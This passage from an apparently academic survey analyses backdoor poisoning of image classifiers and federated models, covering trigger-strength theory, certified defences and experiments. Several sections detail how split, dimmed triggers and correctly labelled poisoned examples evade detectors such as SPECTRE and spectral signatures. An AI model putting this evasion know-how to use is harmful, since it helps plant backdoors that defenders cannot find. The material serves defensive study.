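|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Training weak parts separately removes most of the trigger's effect, because each part appears in only a quarter of the poisoned examples. For strong parts, separate training more than doubles the effect. The model has to learn to predict the target label from a single part, so it gives each part a larger weight, and these weights add up when the attacker uses all four parts together. Each part also becomes more effective alone. Splitting a trigger across training examples can therefore help or hurt the attack even in this simple model, though real images and deep networks will give different numbers.

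### Error bounds for a fixed trigger

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive limits on how well any attack with a constant trigger can work. (They are a different group from the inventors of Neural Cleanse.) They assume the labels are 0 and 1. The attacker alters each training example with probability ρ, the poisoning rate, by adding a fixed vector η and setting its label to 0, and later adds the same η to test inputs. A sum of fixed parts is also a fixed vector, so the results cover a split trigger whose parts always appear together.

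They measure performance by risk, the average loss of the model's predicted probabilities. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's risk, on both clean and triggered inputs, stays within a constant factor of a clean model's risk as the training set grows. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) object in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that this constant can be very large. An attack could meet the definition while the model makes many errors on triggered inputs.

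If the loss is the absolute error, the upper bounds take a simple form:

risk on clean inputs ≤ (R + H) / (1 − ρ)

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (R + H) / ρ

R is the poisoned model's risk on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples. H measures overlap. It is the share of a class's clean inputs that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average, measured along the trigger's direction. H is calculated from the class with the larger share. The bounds hold only if the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the class averages in that direction.

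Suppose the poisoning rate is 5%, R is 0.01, and the clean data follow a normal distribution along the trigger's direction. For a trigger 8 standard deviations long, H is the share of inputs more than 2 standard deviations from the average, about 0.046. The bound on triggered inputs is then 1.1, which is too large to be informative because the absolute error can't exceed 1. For a trigger 12 standard deviations long, H falls to 0.0027 and the bound falls to 0.25. For the same trigger, the bound on clean inputs is only 0.013, because its formula divides by 0.95 instead of 0.05.

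Wang, Kundu and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which depend on how many clean inputs lie near the point to which the trigger moves an image. If there are many, clean and poisoned examples in the same region have conflicting labels, and no learning method can fit both.

The bounds depend on the poisoning rate, the trigger's direction and length, and the distribution of the clean data. A high poisoning rate harms accuracy on clean inputs, and a low one leaves the backdoor poorly learned. A longer trigger lowers both risks by moving images further from the clean data. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If each class is normally distributed with the same covariance, this is the direction of smallest variance. Halving the standard deviation along the trigger has the same effect on H as doubling the trigger's length.

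The minimum trigger length follows from comparing H with the clean model's error. For normally distributed data, H shrinks roughly like exp(−‖η‖² / 32s²), where s is the standard deviation along the trigger. If the clean model's risk falls as a power of the number of training examples n, H has to fall equally fast, so ‖η‖² must grow in proportion to ln n and the minimum length in proportion to √(ln n). Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n and lengthens the minimum trigger by about 41%. The minimum rises because the clean model, which sets the standard for a successful attack, improves with more data. In this analysis, more data don't make a given trigger less effective in absolute terms.

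Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that a trigger succeeds, whatever its norm, if it lies in a direction in which the clean data don't vary at all. An example is a change to a corner pixel that is black in every clean image. Their result helps explain why nearly invisible triggers can work, since image data often have many directions with almost no variation. It also means that one part of a trigger can be effective alone even if its norm is small.

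Their experiments agree with the bounds but test them only loosely. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, longer triggers produced fewer errors, and the best direction was the one with the smallest variance. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two class averages, so the simulation doesn't show which property mattered. On CIFAR-10, increasing a patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised accuracy on triggered images from 87% to 99%.

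### Training strength and test strength

Wang, Kundu and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, but an attacker can choose the training and test strengths separately. For example, an attacker trying to fool a traffic-sign classifier may only be able to put a small sticker on the real sign, but can make the sticker as bright as they like in the poisoned training images. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fix the test strength and vary the training strength α.

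Their data consist of two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Each class follows a normal distribution, with averages −μ and +μ and a common covariance matrix C. The attacker takes examples of class −1 amounting to a fraction φ of the whole training set, adds αv to each, where v is a direction of length 1, and changes the label to +1. The defender then trains a regularised linear model, choosing weights θ that minimise

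average loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

The penalty λ discourages large weights, as in ridge regression and regularised logistic regression. Flynn and colleagues let the number of input dimensions p grow in proportion to the number of examples n, which suits image data better than the classical assumption that examples far outnumber dimensions. They also assume that the trigger is almost unrelated to the difference between the classes, as a small corner patch usually is.

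In this model, the ASR is

Φ( (α_test · h_v − h_μ) / σ )

Here h_v is the trigger alignment (how far one unit of trigger moves the score), h_μ is the benign alignment (the average distance of clean scores from the threshold), and σ is the spread of the scores. The four-part example used the same formula, with a trigger shift of 0.3k, an average margin of 1 and a spread of 0.2.

### Why attack success peaks

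For squared loss, the trigger alignment depends on the training strength as

h_v(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants set by the data, the poisoning rate and the regularisation (C here is a number, not the covariance matrix). At low strength, the poisoned examples hardly differ from ordinary examples of class −1, and the model learns little about the trigger. At high strength, a small weight on the trigger is enough to give those examples the target label, so the model has no reason to learn a larger one. When the attacker then applies a weaker trigger at test time, the small weight doesn't move the score far enough.

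The alignment peaks at α* = √(B/C). Training at half or twice that strength gives 80% of the peak alignment, and training at ten times that strength gives about 20%. Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak also exists for a broad class of convex losses. With logistic loss, the alignment eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α, up to a constant, because examples the model already classifies confidently barely affect its weights. The benign alignment rises with α, which makes clean inputs harder to push across the threshold. Attack success therefore also peaks at a finite training strength.

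A higher poisoning rate increases trigger alignment when the training trigger is weak, but can reduce it when the training trigger is strong.

### Why clean accuracy rises

A poisoned example with a very weak trigger is essentially a mislabelled clean example, so it pulls the model away from the correct rule. A stronger trigger lets the model separate poisoned examples from clean ones, which reduces their interference with the clean task. This raises the benign alignment h_μ, but the effect on accuracy depends on the amount of data.

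If h_μ grew because every weight doubled, all the scores would double and no classification would change. With unlimited data, the gain in h_μ is mostly of this kind once the trigger is strong. With limited data, the weights also contain random error, which contributes an amount ζ to the variance of the scores. Ignoring a small term for the trigger, the clean accuracy is

Φ( h_μ / √(b · h_μ² + ζ) )

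where b is a constant set by the data. If ζ is zero, h_μ cancels and accuracy stays the same. If ζ is positive, a larger h_μ stands out better against the random error, and accuracy rises. Flynn and colleagues calculate that this error accounts for about 20% of the variance in their CIFAR-10 setting, where there are about 3,000 input dimensions and 9,600 training images. A defender who checks only clean accuracy could therefore get a more reassuring result from a model with a stronger training trigger.

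According to a proof for squared loss, a trigger is most effective in the direction where the clean data vary least, because the data provide little signal there to counteract it. Wang, Kundu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument, which makes it more credible, although both proofs assume normally distributed data.

### Checks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18

Flynn and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. They poisoned aeroplane images at a rate of 5%, using a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the corner as the trigger. They tried 20 trigger strengths from 0 to 1.5 in training and kept the strength at 0.5 in testing. They trained logistic regression on the real images and on artificial data with the same averages and covariance, repeating each experiment 25 times. The results for both kinds of data closely followed the predicted curves.

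They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard deep network that their theory doesn't cover. Clean accuracy again rose with the strength of the training trigger, attack success again peaked and then declined, and triggers in low-variance directions worked best. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to linear models, but it comes from one pair of classes and a narrow range of strengths. The patch affects 12 numbers (four pixels in three colours), so a strength of 0.5 changes each by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even the strongest training trigger changes each by only 0.43. The experiment doesn't show where the peak would lie for a larger patch or for ten classes.

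### Is success proportional to strength?

In a trained linear model, the shift in the score is proportional to the trigger's strength at test time. The attack success rate (ASR) is not, because it depends on how many inputs the shift pushes across the threshold. A part with a quarter of the full trigger's strength therefore won't necessarily have a quarter of the full trigger's ASR. In the four-part example, doubling the shift from 0.6 to 1.2 raised the ASR from 2% to 84%.

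Changing only the training strength breaks the relationship altogether, since success eventually falls. Wang, Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a larger trigger makes a more successful attack. The two results are compatible because they vary different things. If the training and test strengths are equal, the formula of Flynn and colleagues gives a shift of

α · h_v(α) = Aα² / (B + Cα²)

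This keeps rising with trigger strength but levels off, like Granziol and Flynn's formula. For small α, it grows with the square of the strength, so halving a weak trigger's strength removes about three quarters of its effect. The loss can be larger in a model that learns its own features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* finds that the trigger's contribution in such a model grows with the fourth power of the strength, so halving the strength leaves a sixteenth of the contribution.

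In Wang, Kundu and colleagues' bounds, attack success also depends on the trigger's direction as well as its strength, measured by its norm. A trigger with a small norm in a direction where clean images barely vary can be more effective than one with a large norm in a direction where they vary widely. Comparing a trigger's parts by their norms can therefore be misleading, particularly when one part is a patch and another is an overlay. For experiments with weakened triggers, readers need to know whether the attacker weakened the trigger in training, at test time or both.

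### Several parts and detection

Wang, Kundu and colleagues model the trigger as a single fixed vector rather than a set of parts, as do Flynn and colleagues. Neither group includes examples with only some of a trigger's parts or tests incomplete sets. Their theorems can show how well the complete trigger works when its parts always appear together, but not whether all the parts are required.

They don't model detection either. High accuracy on clean inputs hides an attack only from a defender who relies on checking accuracy. A training strength that maximises attack success might make the poisoned examples easy to find in the training data, and a weaker trigger might leave traces in the finished model. Peinemann and colleagues, who prove that a single poisoned example can be enough for a backdoor, also explicitly leave detection out of their analysis.

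Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, does analyse detection, using kernel regression as a model of very wide neural networks. The defender looks for a direction in which the model's loss curves unusually sharply as the input changes. For a tight cluster of poisoned examples, the strength of this signal is

R · (Δf)²

where Δf is how far the poison changes the model's output on a triggered input and R depends on the model. Halving the attack's effect cuts the signal to a quarter, so a weak attack can work to some degree before it becomes detectable. In a linear model, R doesn't become small, and the advantage is limited. In some nonlinear models, R approaches zero when the triggered input closely resembles the poisoned training examples, and an attack can then keep its full effect while the signal disappears.

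Granziol proves this for a single undivided trigger, so an attacker doesn't need to split the trigger to evade this kind of detection. The proof also assumes that the model represents all the poisoned examples in nearly the same way. Poisoned examples that carry different parts of a trigger may not meet that condition, and the proof doesn't show whether they would be easier or harder to detect.

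## What can be proved regardless of the trigger's form

Defenders can also use a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that a model's prediction for a given input can't change while the attacker stays within a stated limit. The limit may be on the number of altered training examples, the number of malicious participants, or the distance between the altered data and the original. Within that limit, the guarantee holds whatever the trigger's shape, position or number of parts. There is no guarantee beyond the limit, though the attack may still fail.

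Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds at a given limit on the attacker's changes. If it is 60% at a limit of ten altered pixels, no attack that alters ten or fewer pixels can push test accuracy below 60%.

Dividing a trigger weakens a certificate only if it increases the quantity that the certificate limits, and certificates limit different quantities.

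### Clipping and noise in federated learning

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, proposed what they describe as the first certified defence against backdoors in federated learning. Three of the four authors had also devised the split-trigger attack in *DBA*. CRFL works as follows:

1. The server averages the participants' updates as usual.
2. It clips the new model. If the vector of all the model's parameters is longer than a threshold ρ, the server shrinks it to length ρ.
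3. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends out the noisy model for the next round. After the last round it only clips.
4. To classify an input, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and lets them vote.

The proof compares the attacked training run with a hypothetical run without the attack. Because of the noise, each run produces a distribution of possible models. If the centres of the two distributions are a distance m apart, their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is m²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. The poisoned updates can move the centre only a limited distance, and later honest rounds can't increase the divergence. If the divergence is small enough relative to the winning label's lead, the attack can't change which label wins.

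When all R attackers are alike, the certified radius, or the largest trigger norm that the guarantee covers, is

radius = σ / (R · L · a) · √(V / 2K)

- V measures the winning label's lead. It equals −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²), where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's.
- L limits how much the training gradient can change when an example changes.
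- a is one attacker's influence: its weight in the average, times the factor by which it enlarges its update, the number of local training steps, the learning rate and the share of poisoned examples in each batch.
- K is the product of 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 over the rounds after the attack.

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on loan records and two sets of handwritten characters, including MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images of digits. The formula gives a radius of about 1.3 with their MNIST settings, one attacker among 20 equally weighted participants, and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1. The triggers in their experiments had a norm of only 0.1. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1, and a white patch of 16 pixels on a black background has a norm of 4. The certificate therefore covers the faint triggers they tested but not an ordinary patch.

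Even this radius is overstated, because Xie and colleagues calculate L for examples whose labels stay the same. Their attackers also change the labels, and under the theorem, a changed label is part of the alteration.

In theory, K shrinks with every honest round, and the radius grows without limit. In the MNIST experiment, though, ρ is about 300 times σ when the attack happens, so each round multiplies K by practically 1 and adds practically nothing to the radius. If σ were half of ρ, each round would multiply K by 0.95, and 50 rounds would roughly triple the radius. But noise of that size on each of the model's roughly 7,850 parameters would have a total length about 44 times ρ and would drown out the model.

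The proof also requires a convex loss, which excludes deep networks, and all the experiments use logistic regression. The main analysis covers attackers who act together in a single round, though Xie and colleagues describe how to extend it to repeated attacks.

More noise raises the radius but lowers accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that CRFL stopped a strong attack once the noise was large enough for the radius to cover the trigger, but only with "a huge sacrifice on accuracy". *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that CRFL reached 64% to 74% accuracy and 59% to 70% certified accuracy across eight settings. With 20 participants and three attackers, the paper's own method reached 77% accuracy and 76% certified accuracy, compared with 72% and 69% for CRFL.

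### What splitting does to the CRFL bound

For attackers who use different patterns, the theorem limits

R · Σᵢ (aᵢ · ‖δᵢ‖)²

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the norm of the pattern that attacker i trains on. Take a trigger of length 2 made of four separate parts, each of length 1:

| Attack | Amount of the limit used |
|---|---|
| One attacker with the complete trigger | 4a² |
| Four attackers with one part each | 16a² |
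| Four attackers with the complete trigger | 64a² |
| One attacker with the complete trigger and four times the influence | 64a² |

With four attackers, a split trigger uses a quarter as much of the limit as the complete trigger, so it can stay within a limit that the complete trigger exceeds. But four attackers with parts still use four times as much as one ordinary attacker, because adding attackers increases the total more than using smaller patterns reduces it.

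The calculation doesn't use the complete trigger that the attacker assembles at test time. CRFL guarantees that the attacked model and a clean model give the same label to the same input, including an input with the full trigger. It doesn't guarantee that this label is correct, since a large enough trigger might cause the clean model to mislabel the input too.

### An example with votes from image blocks

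Another kind of certificate is based on votes from separate parts of the input. Suppose a defender cuts a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a dog into 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The model classifies each block with the rest of the image blank, and the defender takes the label with the most votes. If ten blocks vote for "dog", four for "cat" and two for other labels, the final label is "dog".

At worst, altering a block moves its vote from "dog" to "cat" and narrows the lead of six by two. The prediction is safe against two altered blocks, which leave at least 8 votes to 6. Three could produce a tie. The attacker in the table always alters 16 pixels:

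| Arrangement of the 16 pixels | Blocks touched | Worst vote, dog to cat | Within the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square inside a block | 1 | 9 to 5 | Yes |
| One square across the border of two blocks | 2 | 8 to 6 | Yes |
| One square where four blocks meet | 4 | 6 to 8 | No |
| Four small squares, one in each corner block | 4 | 6 to 8 | No |
| Four small squares, each where four blocks meet | 16 | 0 to 16 | No |

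If the guarantee covers two blocks, a compact trigger inside one block is within the limit, but four separated parts in four different blocks exceed it. A compact trigger can also exceed the limit if it lies where four blocks meet, so a guarantee for every possible position must cover four blocks. For four separated parts, each of which could lie at such a junction, it must cover 16.

These are worst cases, and a real attack may do much less. If the backdoor needs all four parts, a model given only one corner block never receives the complete trigger, so the four votes may not change at all and the attack can fail even though it exceeds the guarantee. The danger is greater if each part works alone, because all four blocks may then vote for the target label. Lian and colleagues ran experiments on a separate question, whether parts at the corners help an attack on an ordinary, undivided image.

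The defender can remove the advantage of separated parts by assigning individual pixels to 16 groups in a fixed but scattered order, but this weakens the guarantee for compact triggers without improving it for split ones. A compact square of 16 pixels may then touch all 16 groups, just as scattered pixels may. Scattered pixels are also probably harder to classify than blocks.

### Votes from parts of a graph

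Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, divide the trigger in this scattered way to attack models that assign one label to a whole graph. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges and might represent a molecule or a set of payments. The attack works like the one in *DBA*, except that each participant's part of the trigger is a small pattern of nodes and edges.

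Their defence leaves the backdoored model as it is and changes how it classifies a graph:

1. A hash function, which turns a node's number into a fixed but seemingly random value, assigns the features of each node to one of T groups. It does the same for each edge, using the numbers of the two nodes that the edge joins.
2. The defender builds T subgraphs. Each contains all the nodes but only the features and edges of one group.
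3. The model classifies every subgraph, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label with the lower number wins.

Every edge and every node's features belong to exactly one subgraph, so one alteration changes at most one vote. If the winning label y has T_y votes and the runner-up z has T_z, the prediction is safe against

m* = ⌊(T_y − T_z + b − 1) / 2⌋

alterations, where b is 1 if y wins ties against z and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 24 votes to 6 and b = 1, the limit is nine. The altered nodes and edges needn't be connected, so separating the parts of a trigger uses up no more of the guarantee if the total number of alterations stays the same. Yang and colleagues also prove that nobody can raise the limit without using more information about the model.

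On BITCOIN, a dataset for detecting illicit transactions, the undefended model has an accuracy of 73%. The certified accuracy against 13 alterations is 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50. The largest limit for any graph is 13 alterations with 30 subgraphs and 23 with 50. The standard trigger in the tests joins four nodes by six edges, so it makes at most ten alterations, which is within both limits.

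Attackers can exceed the limits by adding their patterns together instead of merging them, as in an older attack that Yang and colleagues also tested. With four edges per participant, four malicious participants contribute 16 edges in total, but a vote among 30 subgraphs can never tolerate more than 15 alterations.

The certified accuracies are less impressive than they look. The BITCOIN test set has equal numbers of graphs in its two classes, so a model that gave every subgraph the same label would produce unanimous votes and have a certified accuracy of about 50% against 13 alterations. The average graph has only about 15 nodes and 14 edges, so each of 30 subgraphs contains about one edge or one node's features, which gives the model little information. Yang and colleagues tested 100 graphs, and with a sample that small even 58% isn't clearly better than 50%.

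Training the model further on subgraphs from honest participants raised certified accuracy on BITCOIN and two other datasets of small or sparse graphs, but lowered it on three datasets of larger or denser graphs.

Yang and colleagues also report that the vote never gave the target label to a graph on which their attack had succeeded. They say this is partly because dividing the graph scatters the trigger over so many subgraphs that few contain an effective piece. Unlike the limit m*, which applies to every trigger up to a certain size, this result applies only to the triggers they generated.

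### Limits on poisoned examples and changes to the input

Voting can also protect against poisoned training data. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into N partitions, trains one model on each and takes a vote among the models. An altered example can affect only one model, whatever its trigger looks like. Splitting a trigger among the same number of poisoned examples doesn't change the guarantee, but adding more poisoned examples weakens it. Some federated defences apply the same method to groups of participants, and their guarantees hold up to a set number of malicious participants. The guarantee against four attackers is therefore the same whether each has one part of the trigger or all of it.

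A guarantee that covers only the training data, as CRFL's does, leaves the trigger on the test input free. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both. It guarantees the same prediction if the attacker changes at most R training examples and moves the test input by at most a distance d. In one version, the defender combines Deep Partition Aggregation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on the test input. If the correct label wins a share p of the vote without the attack, its guaranteed share under attack is

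(1 − R/N) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − R/N) ) − d/s )

With two classes, the prediction is safe if this share stays above one half. For 100 partitions and p = 0.9, the shares are:

| Altered training examples | No change to the test input | d = s/2 | d = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Twenty altered examples alone don't break this guarantee, and neither does a test change of length s, but the two together do.

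The distance d depends on how much the pixels change in total, not on where they are. Turning sixteen black pixels white is a change of length 4 whether they form one square or four separate parts, so dividing the trigger neither helps nor hurts the attacker. But the certified distances are small. In one set of MNIST experiments, the test change can have a length of at most 0.2, a fifth of what it takes to turn one black pixel white. Within that limit, an overlay spread evenly over the whole image could change each pixel by only about 0.7% of the brightness range. Ordinary patches far exceed the limit, whether or not they are divided.

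The guarantee can also reduce accuracy. A second version of the defence clips the gradients and adds noise throughout training, and certifying it requires training many models. A more recent paper, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), builds on a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in CRFL's proof.

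## Experiments that vary the strength of the trigger

The certificates cover only small changes to the input, so the evidence about most triggers comes from experiments. These can measure how often the attack succeeds, how easily a defender detects it, and how much of the backdoor survives an attempt to remove it. Weakening a trigger doesn't always change all three in the same direction.

### Weakening the trigger in training and testing alike

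Vu and colleagues base their combined trigger on the claim that success, detectability and removability are all proportional to a trigger's strength. Their evidence is a "magnitude test" of three triggers: a warp, a blended overlay and a sharpening filter. They start from each trigger's usual strength K, divide it by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop once the ASR falls below 90%. At each step they record the clean accuracy and the share of test images for which

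C_{K/n}(B_{K/n}(x)) = target label

where B is the trigger function, C is the model and n is the divisor. The model has the same subscript as the trigger, so each step in the formula uses a new model trained on the weaker trigger. The test therefore compares attackers who train and test at the same strength. It doesn't show what happens to one backdoored model when its trigger becomes fainter.

For all three triggers, the ASR fell as the trigger got weaker and dropped steeply once it was very weak, so the ASR was not proportional to strength. Because of the stopping rule, the test also provides little information about ASRs below 90%, where those of the individual parts of a split trigger should lie.

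The magnitude test involves no defence, so it can't support the claims about detection and removal. The closest evidence is a later comparison in which Vu and colleagues apply reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) to their combined trigger at three strengths. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ASR after pruning was 91% at the lowest strength, 66% at a slightly higher one and 100% at the original strength. RNP also ruined these models, leaving clean accuracy at 21% or less in all three cases. On CIFAR-10, RNP removed the backdoor almost completely at the lowest and highest strengths, but at the strength in between it cut clean accuracy to 37%. Neither dataset shows removal becoming steadily easier or harder as strength increases.

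### When the test trigger differs from the training trigger

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the test trigger. Their CIFAR-10 models had learned a trigger made of a 3 by 3 patch of black and grey pixels in one corner of the image. Moving the patch by two or three pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced it sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

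The effect of brightness fits the linear model, in which a stronger test trigger moves the score further in the same direction. *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning* (2023), a master's thesis by Shokri Kalisa, reports that backdoors in jointly trained models work poorly when the test trigger is weaker than the training trigger, and that attacks are more effective when the attacker trains on a weak trigger and tests with a stronger one. An attacker who trains on faint parts and later combines them into a full trigger has the same advantage.

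A defender can exploit the sensitivity to position by altering every image before the model classifies it. Li, Zhai and colleagues tried mirroring the image, and shrinking it by a few pixels then padding the edges at random. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for one network, VGG-19. In the "correctly labelled" attack, the attacker adds a symmetrical trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class.

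| Attack | No defence | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Faint patch | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Correctly labelled | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Opaque patch, varied in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint patch, varied in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Correctly labelled, varied in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

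Mirroring lowered the opaque-patch model's clean accuracy by about one point, and shrinking by four pixels lowered it by about four. The defence fails if the attacker mirrors and shrinks the poisoned images at random during training, as in the last three rows. Mirroring also fails against the symmetrical trigger, because the mirrored trigger looks the same. A split trigger with identical parts in mirrored positions should survive for the same reason.

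The faint patch had a fifth of the opaque patch's opacity, but both had an attack success rate of 100% without a defence. On the same network, Neural Cleanse's unlearning step and a version of fine-pruning each reduced both rates to below 1%. These rates are too close to zero to show a small difference between the patches, but they don't suggest that a trigger five times as strong is five times as easy or as hard to remove.

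### How closely a trigger must match

Instead of weakening the trigger, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, ask how far it can differ from the original and still work. Their measure is called exclusivity. For each triggered image, an optimisation searches for the largest change δ_max to the trigger that still produces the target label. Its length is then compared with that of δ_b, the largest change that the range of pixel values allows:

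exclusivity = 1 − ( ‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖ )^(r√N)

N is the number of pixels in the trigger and r is the range of their values. An exclusivity of 0 means the backdoor still works after the largest possible change to the trigger. A value close to 1 means only a near-exact copy of the trigger activates it. The final score is an average over 100 images.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary patch scored 0%. Qiu and colleagues raised this to 85% by adding correctly labelled training images that carried an incomplete patch. The attack success rate for the complete patch stayed at almost 100%. Huang and colleagues and Vu and colleagues add similar examples.

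The score exaggerates this change. In the same experiment, the length of the largest tolerated change fell by 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68. The score looks more dramatic because its exponent is about 10 for a patch of 36 pixels with three colour values each, so a ratio of 0.86 gives an exclusivity of 79%. The model still accepted some triggers that were very different from the original. The score also combines every kind of change, so it can't replace a test of each subset of the parts.

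Even so, the added examples made the backdoored models much harder to detect. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged them, and STRIP's entropy values for triggered images overlapped heavily with those for clean images. The AUC of MNTD, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones, fell from 96% to 76%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The added examples changed the model's response to incomplete triggers, but the patch had the same size and opacity throughout, so trigger strength can't explain the difference.

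The added examples also made the backdoor harder to remove. MOTH is a defence that retrains a model on recovered triggers to widen the separation between its classes. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR of the ordinary patch to 32%, but the ASR stayed at 99% for the model trained with the added examples. Exclusivity doesn't fully explain this result either. For a faint trigger that varies from image to image, the added examples raised exclusivity only from 22% to 24%, yet the ASR after MOTH rose from 1% to 88%. Either a tiny difference in exclusivity has a large effect, or the examples protect the backdoor in some other way.

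A stricter backdoor, which ignores a trigger with a missing piece, can still respond to a trigger covered in random noise. When Qiu and colleagues added enough noise to reduce clean accuracy from 95% to 70%, the attack success rate was still 91%.

### Weak, partial triggers in the training data

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented attack that uses weakened trigger parts. The attack targets defences that depend on latent separability. The attacker can alter some of the training data but doesn't control the training.

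In one version, Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is a picture blended faintly over the whole image. For training, the attacker cuts this picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each poisoned image at reduced opacity. Half of the poisoned images get the target label, and the rest keep their correct labels. At test time, the attacker uses the complete picture at its normal opacity.

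The other version, Adaptive-Patch, uses four patches. Each poisoned image carries one of them, partly transparent, and two thirds of these images keep their correct labels. At test time, the attacker adds two opaque patches at once.

The correctly labelled images prevent the model from learning that any piece of the trigger indicates the target label. To fit both sets of labels, the model has to use the trigger together with the rest of the image, which should bring the poisoned examples closer to the clean ones in its representation. Using different pieces in different images should also spread the poisoned examples out. The correct labels also weaken the backdoor, and the stronger trigger used at test time is meant to compensate.

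In the main experiment, Qi and colleagues gave the target label to 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer defences, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn checks statistically whether a class contains two groups, and SPECTRE improves on spectral signatures by using statistics that outliers distort less. Each defence removed suspicious examples, and the researchers then trained a new model on the rest. In the table, the first figure under each defence is the share of the 150 poisoned images that it found, and the second is the ASR of the new model.

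| Attack | ASR, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.9% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 100% / 1.1% | 99.1% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.8% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% / 93.1% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 94.8% |
| Ordinary overlay | 89.0% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 87.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 78.2% | 6.9% / 69.0% |

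Both adaptive attacks survived all four defences, with clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model. The SPECTRE results are the clearest evidence that the adaptive design works, because SPECTRE found almost every poisoned example from the ordinary attacks and hardly any from the adaptive ones. Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary overlay completely, so their failure on Adaptive-Blend can't be attributed to the new design.

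The results were less consistent in other settings. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, spectral signatures found 43% of the examples from Adaptive-Blend and 74% of those from Adaptive-Patch. SPECTRE missed both attacks on GTSRB, but it also missed the ordinary overlay. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE found all the examples from the ordinary overlay and none from Adaptive-Blend, as on CIFAR-10. The choice of network also affected detection. With VGG-16 in place of the smaller ResNet-20, spectral signatures found more than half the poisoned CIFAR-10 examples from each attack.

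### Dividing the trigger and keeping correct labels

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the Adaptive-Blend design to see which ones mattered against SPECTRE:

| Poisoned training data | ASR, no defence | Examples found | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overlay | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Partial, fainter overlay | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Complete overlay, some correct labels | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
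| Partial, fainter overlay, some correct labels | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Dividing and dimming the overlay hid about a third of the poisoned examples, too few to keep the backdoor working after retraining. Keeping the ordinary overlay and adding correctly labelled examples hid far more, but greatly lowered the attack success rate. Combining the divided, dimmed overlay with the correctly labelled examples worked much better than using either alone. The experiment always divided and dimmed the overlay at the same time, so we can't tell how much each of those two changes contributed.

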